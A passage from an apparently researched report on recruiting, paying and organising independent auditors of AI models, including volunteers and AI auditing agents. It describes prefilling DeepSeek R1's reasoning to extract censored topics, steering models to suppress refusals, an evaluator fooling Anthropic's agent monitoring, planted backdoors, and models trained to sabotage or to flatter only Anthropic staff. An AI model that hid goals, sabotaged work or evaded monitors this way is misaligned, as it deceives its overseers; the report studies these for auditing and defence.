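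Employers with less money have a better chance of recruiting people early in their careers and people outside California. A salary of $120,000 is a large pay rise for a postdoc, and the AI Security Institute's range is good by the standards of British universities. Neither salary is likely to tempt a researcher with five years' experience and a mortgage in San Francisco. The consumer organisation could therefore look for a practitioner who has just finished a doctorate, and pay a more senior one for a few days to criticise the work.

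Nonprofit research organisations have an advantage in hiring foreigners because they are exempt from the lottery that US companies generally have to enter for H-1B skilled-worker visas. METR tells applicants that it can probably sponsor them outside the lottery. Anthropic also sponsors visas, but warns that it can't for every role and candidate. A foreign researcher who has already lost the lottery once may accept a considerably lower salary to work for an exempt employer. A consumer organisation would need to check whether it qualifies, since research must be one of a nonprofit's main activities.

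### Where fellowship graduates go

The data on where trained people end up are reassuring about safety research in general, but not very informative about outside audits. In 2025, the compiler of the collection of 647 fellowship alumni estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs but not on their safety teams. He judged each case quickly by eye and offered the figure as a rough guide. It excludes people on the labs' safety teams, where an interpretability researcher would be most likely to go, so the total share at labs must be at least 4.5% and could be several times higher.

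An earlier survey has the same gap. In 2024 MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of those it could have reached. About half worked or were interning on making AI safe, a group that, according to MATS, generally included people on labs' safety teams. Another 29% did safety research independently, and only one person worked on making models more capable. The results suggest that MATS alumni rarely abandon safety work, though those who had may have been less likely to reply.

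The more recent MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, isn't reliable evidence of how many alumni join the frontier labs. Its table has one column for the share of alumni at an "AI safety org" and another for the share at a "frontier lab", a term it doesn't define. Weighted by the number of respondents, the shares are about 95% and 81%, so at least three-quarters of respondents would have to be in both columns. In the latest cohort, all 18 people are listed as being at a frontier lab and 17 of them as being at a safety organisation. The "frontier lab" column probably measures something else or contains an error.

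Someone could get a better count by looking up where every fellow who worked on interpretability was employed one year after their fellowship, then sorting the employers into labs, interpretability companies, other outside organisations and everything else. MATS has had about 90 such fellows so far, on the earlier estimate, so this would take a few days.

The count would be worth doing because keeping people may be much cheaper than training them. Suppose two-thirds of new practitioners leave for labs, companies or other fields. To gain five more outside auditors, a funder would have to train 15 more people or persuade five existing practitioners who would otherwise leave to stay. Either would raise the expected net gain from about ten auditors a year to about 15. If only a tenth leave, training more people is the better use of the money. Without the count, funders have to guess which case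 applies.

### Moves into the labs and out of them

Universities are losing people to the labs. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026), writing with Bharat Chandar, reports that friends and colleagues have left academic jobs at prestigious universities, including the pair's own, Stanford and Texas. Frazier and Chandar worry that AI expertise is becoming concentrated in the companies. Besides the money, lab researchers get to use models months before the public does. The essay gives no numbers and covers academia broadly, so it doesn't show how many of those who left could have audited a model.

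Students leave for labs too. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was about to pause a PhD indefinitely to join a team at Anthropic that deliberately trains flaws into models so that researchers can study them, which is good preparation for auditing. The student hoped to do useful safety work and gain experience at a leading lab, and also mentioned savings. A university can't match that combination by raising its stipend a little. Interpretability companies also recruit from universities. Some professors are on leave at Goodfire, and their universities will benefit from the arrangement if they return.

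Some people leave the labs for outside organizations. Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, left in late August 2026, and Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind by mid-September. Both were joining METR to investigate incidents in which AI systems depart from people's instructions or intentions, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026), which draws on their interviews with NBC News. Engels was a lead author on the DeepMind interpretability team's announcement of its change of direction, and he is probably one of the few people anywhere who could lead an interpretability audit. Barnes made a similar move in 2022, when she left OpenAI and founded METR.

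In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety, and that the public can't see what happens inside the companies. He wants to change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. Someone who shares this view can't do the same job inside a lab at any salary. That is a reason to join an outside organisation that already has access to the labs, but it may not attract people to an unknown auditor without access.

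These departures shouldn't be mistaken for a trend. News coverage will exaggerate the flow out of labs, because a researcher who leaves one with a warning about human extinction gets interviewed on television, while the ordinary move from a university to a lab attracts little attention. Two experienced people are still a significant gain for a field with perhaps 40 practitioners, even if METR will mostly use them to investigate incidents rather than to conduct audits for others.

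Individual moves also don't show how long auditors usually stay, so an employer has to plan for a range. If people stay three years on average, a team of four will lose someone every nine months. If they stay 18 months, it will lose someone every four and a half months and spend much of its time recruiting.

A consumer organisation that trained its own auditor would be hit especially hard if the auditor left. Training a software engineer on a salary of $120,000 for forty weeks would cost about $120,000 with overheads, not counting the mentor's pay. If the engineer then did one year of audits and left for METR, they would have spent almost as long learning as working. That would help the field, but the organisation would struggle to justify the expense to its members. For this reason, charities and universities will train too few people unless somebody else pays. The obvious candidates are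 foundations or governments that want outside audits.

### What might keep an auditor

Access to models is probably the strongest attraction after pay, and for some people it will come first. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Few lab employees ever see inside their competitors, so labs cannot match this access. METR's August advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes working inside the labs to investigate incidents and test how the companies monitor their own AI agents.

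Most organisations can't offer auditors access to the internals of the best closed models. They can offer open-weight models, which are less advanced but come without a confidentiality agreement. An auditor can examine every weight, change anything in the model and publish the code. Someone who mainly wants to study the newest models will be unhappy with this, so a consumer organisation should look for a person who cares more about what ordinary shoppers use.

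Freedom to publish matters to researchers because their next job depends on what they have published. In September Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier labs with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo thinks the plan fails from the start if Anthropic reserves any right to redact, and that Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

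Chiodo's position is too strict for closed models. A report that explained exactly how to disable a company's monitoring could help an attacker, and no company would agree to let an auditor publish it. But "proprietary" could cover almost anything a developer would rather keep quiet. A fairer contract would narrowly define the categories of information that can be withheld, let someone other than the developer settle disputes, and require the published report to mark each cut and give the reason. Researchers would then know, before taking the job, roughly what they could publish under their own names.

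Computing power is easier to supply. If a data-centre processor costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the $100,000 in the team's budget would cover eight of them for 5,000 hours, or almost seven months of continuous use. That is plenty for auditing a modest-sized assistant but not for training large sparse autoencoders for the biggest models, and the employer should make this clear at the interview.

Job security may matter almost as much as pay. A MATS alumnus who had applied for safety jobs for years wrote in 2024 that working on short-term grants had become too stressful. A three-year contract at $150,000 a year could be more attractive than a renewable one-year grant at $180,000, and it would give the employer time to recover the cost of training. An employer could also match the incentive to stay that lab shares provide by paying a cash bonus to anyone who stays for three years. If the bonus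 were 15% of salary for each year worked, someone earning $150,000 a year would receive $67,500.

METR matches pension contributions up to 8% of salary and offers 21 weeks of parental leave, according to its *Careers* page. Its job-board profile lists allowances for taxis, wellbeing and training that add up to $27,750 a year. Smaller organisations will struggle to provide all these benefits, but they can offer part-time and remote work, whereas METR expects technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week.

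Joint posts could suit professors and postdocs who would never leave a university entirely. A professor who spends two days a week at an audit organisation keeps their students and laboratory, and may bring some of those students into audits. Two eight-hour days a week for 40 weeks is 640 hours a year, enough for one thorough audit and some work checking others. However, fixed legal deadlines can clash with the exam season, so a joint post works better for the headphones audit, which can wait a month, than for an evaluation due every 120 days.

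Fixed-term secondments can bring in people whose employers won't let them go permanently. A university could lend a postdoc to the AI Security Institute for a year and get back someone with experience of real audits. Someone on loan from a lab would have scarcer skills, but would also know they were going back to their old job. That would matter little if they taught methods or helped build test models. They shouldn't judge their own employer or its closest competitor.

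### Auditors with shares in a lab or hopes of a job there

The best people to recruit often still own shares in a lab. Barnes has written that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner if she had had more frequent chances to, and that OpenAI didn't let her donate them or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of them. A pledge like this removes most of the donor's personal gain from a higher share price, but the donor still gains on the other 20% and may want the charity to receive more. Selling the shares avoids both problems where the company allows it.

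Coxon's case shows why a rule about auditors' shares has to cover competitors as well. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but Mills reports that he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Someone who audited Anthropic while holding OpenAI shares could in theory profit from a damning report. The Illinois ban on financial interests between auditor and developer seems not to cover shares in a competitor.

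Labs can also gain financial influence over the auditing organisation itself. According to 金融界, METR refuses funding from frontier labs and their staff but accepts computing power from them. Its income comes from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. The free computing power is worth real money, and a lab could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. The usual defence, which is fair in METR's case, is that evaluators of closed models need the labs' cooperation anyway, so they would gain little by refusing the computing power. Auditors of open-weight models don't need this help and have no good reason to accept it.

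An auditor's hope of a future job at a lab is harder to regulate than shares because nobody has to declare it. Low pay also makes that hope stronger. An auditor on $120,000 could gain more than $300,000 a year in salary by moving to a lab, compared with about $43,000 for someone in the middle of METR's range (excluding shares in both cases). Underpaying auditors therefore threatens their independence as well as recruitment.

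Such hopes could bias a report in either direction. An auditor might go easy on a company to stay on good terms with it, or exaggerate a finding to get noticed. The same hopes could also encourage good work, since labs need to find real flaws and so have reasons to hire people who can. This is more plausible for technical mistakes that a lab wants to fix than for a commercial preference that it wants to hide, so the headphones case is close to the worst one.

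Auditors who work inside a company form ties to it even if it doesn't pay them. In Krywko's report, Chiodo warns that embedded auditors go to Friday drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticise, and Edwards calls Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In at least one case, though, an embedded tester still reported serious problems. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR published that result, along with the more favourable finding that Anthropic would have caught him almost immediately if it had also monitored his notes. One short visit doesn't show how an auditor would behave after two years there, so rotating people every few months would be sensible.

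Financial auditing has a partial remedy. Under US law, an accounting firm generally can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar rule for AI could stop auditors from joining a developer for a year after auditing it. The drawback would be considerable in such a small field, since some practitioners would refuse audit work to keep their options open. Fewer would refuse if the rule applied only to the company they had audited, and employers could pay more to people who accept it.

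The consumer organisation can be stricter than a state because it needs only two people. It could require that neither owns shares in the assistant's developer or its main competitors, or has a job application pending at any of them. It could also ask both to agree not to work for the developer for a year after the report. If the best available practitioner can't meet these terms, they could still declare the connection and criticise a draft, while someone else signs the findings.

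## What volunteers and civil-society organisations can do

The consumer organisation could probably get its headphones audit without matching lab pay, but it would have to keep the question narrow and pay a practitioner for some weeks to plan the work and check the results. Volunteers could do much of the rest, particularly repeat tests on new versions of the assistant. They shouldn't be the only people behind an accusation against a named company, and they can't certify that a model has no hidden problems.

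No civil-society organisation appears to have published a white-box audit of a commercial model carried out by volunteers. The closest examples come from researchers working alone or in pairs, hobbyists, and contest entrants.

### Cases so far

Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, examined the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 when it was a few days old. Rager was an independent researcher and Bau a professor at Northeastern University. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they inserted a few words at the start of that reasoning and let the model continue. R1 normally responded that it did not know about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but after the words "I know this" it described them in detail. A longer insertion, about having to avoid sensitive topics, made it list Falun Gong, Tibetan independence and several other topics. Two colleagues read an early version of the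 work, and anyone could repeat it in an online notebook.

This falls short of a white-box audit because Rager and Bau didn't record or alter any activations. They also caution that they don't fully understand how the lists relate to the model's behaviour. According to the inserted text, R1's training forbade sensitive topics, so R1 may simply have guessed which ones a Chinese company would forbid. Similarly, if an auditor told the shopping assistant that it had orders to promote certain brands, and it then named its developer's brands, the answer would be worth following up but would prove very little.

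In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) searched the internals of nine open-weight models from five developers for political censorship. He is chief scientist at a company called MACE AI and the paper's only author. His linear probes separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls with 100% accuracy, but they did equally well at separating prompts about food from prompts about technology, and at reproducing labels he had shuffled at random. In one model, each prompt produced 4,096 numbers, and a formula with that many coefficients can usually separate 48 prompts however they are labelled. Probes trained on the real labels did better than those trained on shuffled labels only when he tested them on prompts they hadn't seen.

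He then tried to suppress the political signal while four of the models were writing:

new activation = activation − α × (activation · v) × v

v is the direction that distinguishes sensitive prompts from controls, scaled to length 1, and the dot product measures how much of that direction is present. Three of the models then gave accurate factual answers, while the fourth often substituted the wrong historical events. Frank describes this as removing the direction, but in his formula a strength of 1 would do that. In the model he tested most thoroughly, most refusals persisted at a strength of 2 and none remained at 8. A strength of 8 reverses the direction's contribution and makes it seven times as large. The experiment still shows that the direction can affect the answers, but it is weaker evidence that the direction's normal presence causes the censorship. A second auditor should have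 raised this before publication. Frank published his code and data, so others can check the rest.

An audit for gender bias comes closer to what the consumer organisation needs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes changing a model's internal representation of gender, instead of the words in the prompt as in the usual black-box test, and seeing whether its decisions change. On a credit-scoring task, the black-box test found little bias in Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, while the white-box test found a lot. When the researchers replaced explicit statements of gender with names that strongly implied it, the black-box results moved towards the white-box ones.

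The same procedure could work for headphones. An auditor would build a steering vector from passages about the developer's products and its rivals' products. The auditor would then add the vector in increasing amounts while the assistant compares two unbranded products, and record how the recommendation changes. If the recommendation changed a lot, the organisation could look for ordinary questions that have the same effect, such as questions mentioning a feature found only on the developer's headphones. Readers would understand those questions much more easily than a steering vector.

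Hobbyists can now run similar experiments in a browser. In *Banana in, Bostrom out*, a software developer at a nonprofit, who had been learning interpretability since late February 2026, describes using a free tool on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. The developer asked Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to complete a description of a fictional superintelligence. The model normally wrote that the superintelligence's purpose was to "help humanity achieve a state of lasting peace", but after the developer removed one direction, labelled "China" in the tool, it wrote that the purpose was to "bring about the end of the world".

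The developer also ran the model repeatedly without the intervention, and the alarming ending still appeared in some runs. At a low randomness setting, it appeared in 20 of 20 runs with the direction removed and in 5 of 20 with nothing removed. Readers pointed out that the model was writing science fiction, in which machines commonly want either peace or destruction, and that counting exact phrases was a poor way to measure the effect. Their comments were a useful and free review, but nobody can rely on getting one.

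Contests have attracted more volunteers, but in Jane Street's contest, cost limited what they could try. Kruger thought he would have run out of time if he hadn't rented processors by the hour. The astrophysicist who found the Game of Life ruled out magnifying the weight changes in the large models because it was too expensive, according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*.

Civil-society groups have more experience testing what models write than examining their internals. Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (2025) examines the output of language models with a censorship detector that two of the group's researchers designed. It is a black-box study and shouldn't count as an interpretability audit, but it shows that a public-interest group can design its own test of a model and publish the results at an academic conference.

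### What part-time training produces

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, teaches ARENA's material to people who can't leave their jobs. Its first round ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. The organisers chose 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Participants met every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00 for 14 weeks and, outside the project weeks, studied at home for nearly three and a half hours a week. That comes to about 140 hours, about 50 of them on interpretability and the workings of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

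The round cost A$18,880, or A$899 (about US$580) per participant, and one more student would have added only A$382. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, the organisers' report, warns that the cost would have been much higher if the budget had covered their own pay, and the venues were also free. The round would still be cheap at several times the price. Its structure seems to matter, since participants gave themselves, on average, a 42% chance of finishing the ARENA material alone.

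*One week left* (2026), an advertisement for TARA teachers, reports that nine of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom the programme tracked found a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. This is encouraging, but there is no comparison group, and people willing to give up 14 Saturdays might have found such positions anyway. The programme has since grown. Early in 2026 it had accepted about 75 people in six Asia-Pacific cities, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*.

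A TARA graduate should be able to run a written procedure and notice when the code has failed. TARA's fifty hours are too few to learn which procedure to choose or when to distrust its result, so the next step is supervised research. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, offers this remotely and part-time. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week on a mentor's project for three months, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, and SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student.

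SPAR offered more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) reports that the previous round's demonstration day included work on mechanistic interpretability and that some earlier projects had reached major machine-learning conferences. It doesn't give the number of projects that failed.

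SPAR may be the closest thing to a ready-made volunteer audit team. Three participants working ten hours a week for 13 weeks would supply 390 hours, within the 100 to 500 that an audit of one narrow question might take. The consumer organisation would have to persuade a suitable mentor to propose the headphones project and then wait for the next round. The mentor would also have to accept that the result might be dull, which is hard for someone who needs publishable papers.

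### Five hours a week

Most volunteers can't give ten hours a week. At five hours a week, the 200 hours of basic training would take 40 weeks. Fully training a software engineer, which takes 32 to 49 weeks full-time, would take five to seven and a half years. Almost nobody will become a practitioner this way, so a volunteer group needs to recruit people who already have most of the skills or give its members work that requires only some of them.

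One volunteer working at the same rate would need 20 to 100 weeks for an audit. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and at least three successors (Qwen3, 3.5 and 3.6) within two years, so a new version came out at least every eight months on average. In that time the volunteer could work about 175 hours, enough for only the shortest audits. A late result might still be useful, because businesses can keep running a downloaded model long after its developer has replaced it.

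A group is faster. If ten volunteers each spend one of their five weekly hours on meetings and handovers, they have 40 hours a week left between them, the same as one full-time person. They could finish in 3 to 13 weeks if the work could be split freely, but some steps have to wait for others, since nobody can rerun the suspicious conditions until the first results are in. A weekend hackathon would be too short, because five people working two eight-hour days have only 80 hours, and they would spend some of those installing software.

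### Suitable and unsuitable tasks

Volunteers are best at repeating a test that a practitioner has already designed. They can run the 500 shopping questions on a new version of the assistant or on competing assistants, and rerun a published probe with its controls. Reproducing a calculation can be even easier. *SteerCheck* (2026), which examines the reliability of steering audits, comes with scripts that regenerate its main tables from saved data in under a minute on an ordinary computer. Running them would expose a mistake in the final analysis, but couldn't reveal that somebody had recorded the wrong activations.

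Reading answers is another good job for volunteers, and a consumer organisation might do it better than a lab. Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. If three members each read all 500 of the assistant's answers, at a minute per answer, they would need 25 hours in total. Members also know how people shop, and some could write questions in other languages. Language can matter, since R1's list of forbidden topics was much more general when Rager and Bau questioned it in Chinese.

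The procedure has to specify the sample size, because small tests can produce striking results by chance. An eight-prompt screen suggested to Frank that political bias was widespread across models, but most of the effect disappeared when he used 32 prompts. If volunteers put eight questions to each of 46 assistants with no brand preference, one or two of the assistants would pick the developer's headphones at least seven times by luck. With 32 questions, an unbiased assistant would have about a one in 100,000 chance of picking them at least 28 times.

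Repeating an old test on a new version can also give false reassurance. Across three generations of Qwen models, Frank found that refusals to answer politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero. But an AI judge rated the newest generation's answers as the most slanted, so a test that counted only refusals would have wrongly suggested that the problem had gone away. Similarly, a new version of a shopping assistant might stop openly recommending its developer's headphones and start criticising other brands instead. A practitioner should read a sample of answers from each new version and change the test if necessary.

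White-box results need a practitioner's judgement too, because a change inside the model may have little effect on what it writes. Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), identified components that seemed to help trigger refusals in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. When Frank intervened on a whole group of them, the model still refused 29 of 30 requests, compared with all 30 before. A volunteer who had measured only the internal effect might have reported these components as the cause of the refusals.

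Searching a model for anything suspicious is a poor use of most volunteers, because even specialists struggle with open-ended search. Qin, Hua and colleagues built tools to find what triggers a hidden behaviour. The tools worked on simple examples but failed in more realistic settings. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were trying to explain, which a volunteer in an open-ended search would not.

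Automatic scanners make it easier to search for backdoors, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has none. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a practical scanner for open-weight models, which a volunteer could reasonably run as one check among several. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* tested a range of published scanners on a model with a hidden trigger. Every scanner that could run on a language model missed the trigger, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organiser designed the model and wanted an interesting contest, so this may be an unusually hard case, but a dishonest developer could also create one.

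Some of the free tools also come from the companies whose models need auditing. Alibaba built the sparse autoencoders on Neuronpedia's *qwen3.5-9b* (2026) page. They are convenient for exploring an Alibaba model, but an auditor should confirm anything important, including an apparent lack of bias, with a tool the developer didn't build.

Neither volunteers nor practitioners should certify that an assistant has no hidden preference. If a preference appears in one shopping question out of 10,000, a test of 500 such questions has a 95% chance of missing it.

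### Four ways to organise the work

The table compares four arrangements, using the earlier estimates of $113 an hour for audit work at civil-society pay and $320 at Transluce's. The costs are planning estimates, since no organisation seems to have published a budget for such work.

| | Cost to the organisation | Time to a result | Continuity | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in-house expert | About $181,000 a year | About three months, after hiring | Poor if the expert leaves | Nobody to challenge the expert |
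| Specialist team shared by ten organisations | $72,000–$205,000 a year each | About two months, plus any queue | Good | A dominant member or funder |
| University clinic | $17,000–$48,000 a term, unless the university pays | One or two terms | Students change every term | University funding from AI companies |
| Volunteers with a written procedure and expert review | $9,000–$17,000 per new version, after a paid first audit | One to two months | Fair if they keep good records | Volunteers' hopes of jobs |

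An in-house expert would earn $120,000, plus 30% for overheads and $25,000 for computing. Hiring one makes sense only if the organisation has several audits a year to do. The expert would also need an outside reviewer, who would be easy to cut from the budget.

A shared team of four auditors could give each of ten organisations 640 hours a year, enough for one thorough audit and some smaller checks. If one auditor leaves, three remain. A shared team is the best permanent arrangement, but the organisations have to agree on whose question comes first and on a rule for conflicts of interest. For example, a member that earns commission on headphone sales shouldn't vote on whether to audit a shopping assistant.

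University clinics already do related work. In Duke Law's *AI Audits and Access to Justice Practicum*, students audit and test AI tools with courts, legal aid providers and nonprofits. George Mason University's *Partner with the TEACH Cybersecurity + AI Clinic* offers community organisations free help from students guided by professionals. *AI Consulting with Civil Society Organizations* describes a course at Northeastern in which 15 graduate students advised five nonprofits between January and April 2025, mainly on communications. None of these descriptions mentions examining a model's internals. Northeastern would be an obvious place to try adding this to a clinic or course, because it also has Bau's interpretability group.

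The estimate for a clinic assumes six students who work eight hours a week for 14 weeks. If they spend half their time learning the methods, 336 hours are left for the audit. The estimate also assumes 150 hours of a practitioner's time, enough for the practitioner to complete a simple audit alone. A clinic is therefore more useful for training auditors than for saving practitioners' time. A clinic may also need more than one term. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (2026) describes a six-month course that made good progress on tools for legal aid but left much work to do before anyone could pilot them. Duke Law's *648A Advanced AI Audits Practicum* describes an optional second term, which would help because experienced students could teach the new ones.

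Organising volunteers is more worthwhile when there are many versions to check. The estimate allows 40 hours for a practitioner's review and 80 for a coordinator at $50 an hour. A practitioner repeating the audit alone might need 100 hours, so volunteers save about 60 hours of the practitioner's time per version. That hardly justifies running a group for one version, but over ten versions it adds up to about 600 hours, more than a third of a practitioner's working year.

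For its first headphones audit, the consumer organisation should combine these arrangements. It could pay a recent PhD graduate for 250 hours to design and lead the audit, and a more senior practitioner for 40 hours to try to refute the findings. Volunteers would write shopping questions, read the answers and test the competing assistants. The 290 paid hours would cost about $33,000 at civil-society pay rates or $93,000 at Transluce's rates. If the audit finds something, the organisation will have a tested procedure for its volunteers to use when the next version appears, and a good argument for asking other consumer groups to share the cost of a team.

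### Liability, confidentiality and turnover

A developer that loses sales after a false accusation may sue, most likely targeting the organisation that published the report. In the United States, federal law often protects a nonprofit's volunteers from liability for ordinary carelessness, but it doesn't protect the nonprofit itself. The organisation should therefore have insurance and have a lawyer read the report before publication. It should also claim only what it measured. "The assistant chose its developer's headphones in 350 of 500 questions" is much easier to defend than "the company rigged its assistant". Giving the developer two weeks to respond to a draft is fair, and the response may reveal a mistake in time to correct it.

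Volunteers need rules about investigating people as well as models. While looking for clues to the Jane Street triggers, Kruger searched the profiles, archived code and personal websites of those he believed had built the models, and published their names and interests. This didn't lead him to a correct answer. In a dispute with a real company, doing the same could expose named employees to harassment, so the organisation should forbid it.

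Volunteers should keep to open-weight models, since no developer is likely to let thirty strangers with ordinary laptops record a closed model's activations. The organisation will still need to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train the next version to pass. Rager and Bau raise this problem with publishing audit methods in general, but they published theirs because similar techniques were already well known.

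The organisation could keep the questions private until it releases the results, and write new ones for the next version. It could publish a cryptographic hash of the questions in advance, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word, to show that it didn't pick them afterwards to suit its conclusion. The backdoor-recovery challenge used a similar commitment to fix its answer before entrants began. It also published a hash of each model file, and an organisation could use such hashes to confirm that all its volunteers had tested the same weights.

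Good volunteers will leave. If they took paid work as often as the TARA graduates did, a group of ten would lose six members in a year. Training six replacements at TARA's 2025 price would cost only about $3,500, so losing the departing members' knowledge matters more than the expense. Two people should learn each step of the procedure, and everyone should record failed runs as well as successful ones. The organisation could also ask former members to review one audit a year, unless they now work for the developer or one of its competitors.

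## How far AI agents reduce the number of people needed

AI agents can already write much of the code for an audit, run the standard tests and suggest what might be wrong with a model. They could plausibly halve the hours people spend on each audit. An audit still needs a practitioner, because agents overlook evidence in their own results and report problems that don't exist. People may also ask for more audits if they become cheaper.

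### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is a language model that plans and runs an audit of another model with little human direction. The agent writes a request, such as a question for the target model. A program carries out the request and returns the result, which the agent uses to write its next request.

For the headphones audit, a person would give the agent the downloaded assistant, a set of tools and an instruction to look for hidden commercial preferences. The agent might first ask for gift ideas and notice that the developer's headphones come up often. It would record this as a hypothesis, then write and run a script that swaps the brand names in a few hundred questions. It could also call a white-box tool that describes the assistant's activations in words. If the descriptions kept mentioning a customer who is ready to buy, the agent could repeat the questions with and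 without a mention of a credit card. Finally, it would write a report.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) gives a similar example. An agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

The agent in AuditBench, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, also keeps a research log and a list of suspected behaviours. It runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After it has written 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words), it cuts its list to at most ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them is right. The raw output of white-box tools was too long and noisy for the agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to build several stages of filtering.

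If the agent's model costs $5 per million tokens written and $1 per million read, and the agent rereads a million tokens of its own conversation, a run like this would cost a little over $1, plus the cost of running the target model. Sheshadri and colleagues made 16 runs for each combination of 56 models and 13 sets of tools, 11,648 in all. The AI Security Institute's human team had 48 hours per model. At that rate, the same work would take one auditor about 350 years.

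### Success rates and false alarms

In July 2025, Anthropic tested three kinds of agent: one that investigates a model in depth, one that builds a test for a behaviour a person has described, and one that holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tried a conversation agent on five versions of a Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The table compares these results with AuditBench's.

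| Test | Result | Clean models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, July 2025 | Found one model's hidden goal in 13% of runs, or 42% when many runs were pooled | No clean models |
| Test builder, July 2025 | Told models with and without a behaviour apart in 88% of runs | Counted within the 88% |
| Conversation agent, July 2025 | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, with a person reviewing transcripts | No figure |
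| Saboteur test, January 2026 | Agent alone flagged 1 of 3 saboteurs; a person using it caught all 3 | None of 2 |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Success in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | No clean models |

The investigator often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling many runs helped because different runs start from different hypotheses. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, ten runs will include at least one right answer about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But a person or another agent must then recognise the right answer among about nine wrong ones. The 42% figure may also overstate how well the method works, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same model it used for the test.

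Repeating runs helps less when the agent never sees the behaviour. In AuditBench, the agent that could only chat with the model under audit identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent would find a particular behaviour, such as a preference for headphones.

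The saboteur test is the best evidence on how agents and people work together. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them, and two saboteurs' average scores were similar to the clean models'. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

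Two hours for five models is 24 minutes each, compared with the institute's 48 hours. The comparison exaggerates the saving, since nobody had trained the saboteur models to hide what they were doing, and Bowman already had a working agent and long experience of reading its output. Two clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

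AuditBench does not measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and a run counts as a success if even one of its ten guesses is right. That is a sensible way to compare tools, but a consumer organisation would have to check all ten guesses before publishing.

The gain from white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. One reason is that they distracted the agent. For example, one tool altered activations to make the target more honest, but the target often reported faults it didn't have. The agent then pursued these false leads instead of more useful ones, and its overall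 success rate fell to 22.3%.

One planted behaviour made the models praise everything that Anthropic's researchers showed them but treat other users normally, much as the shopping assistant might show a preference for headphones only with certain customers. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. The agent succeeded with a black-box tool that makes the target write the user's side of a conversation, because the targets invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could use the same tool on the shopping assistant to see what kind of customer it invents.

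All these figures probably understate what agents can do now, because they come from agents built on models much weaker than today's best. But newer target models may also be harder to audit, so the success rate may not have risen as fast as the agents' general ability.

### Tools that translate activations into text

White-box tools looked more useful in a test that Anthropic published in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation, h, into a written description. The second produces a reconstruction, h′, from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and h′, so the description has to carry information about h.

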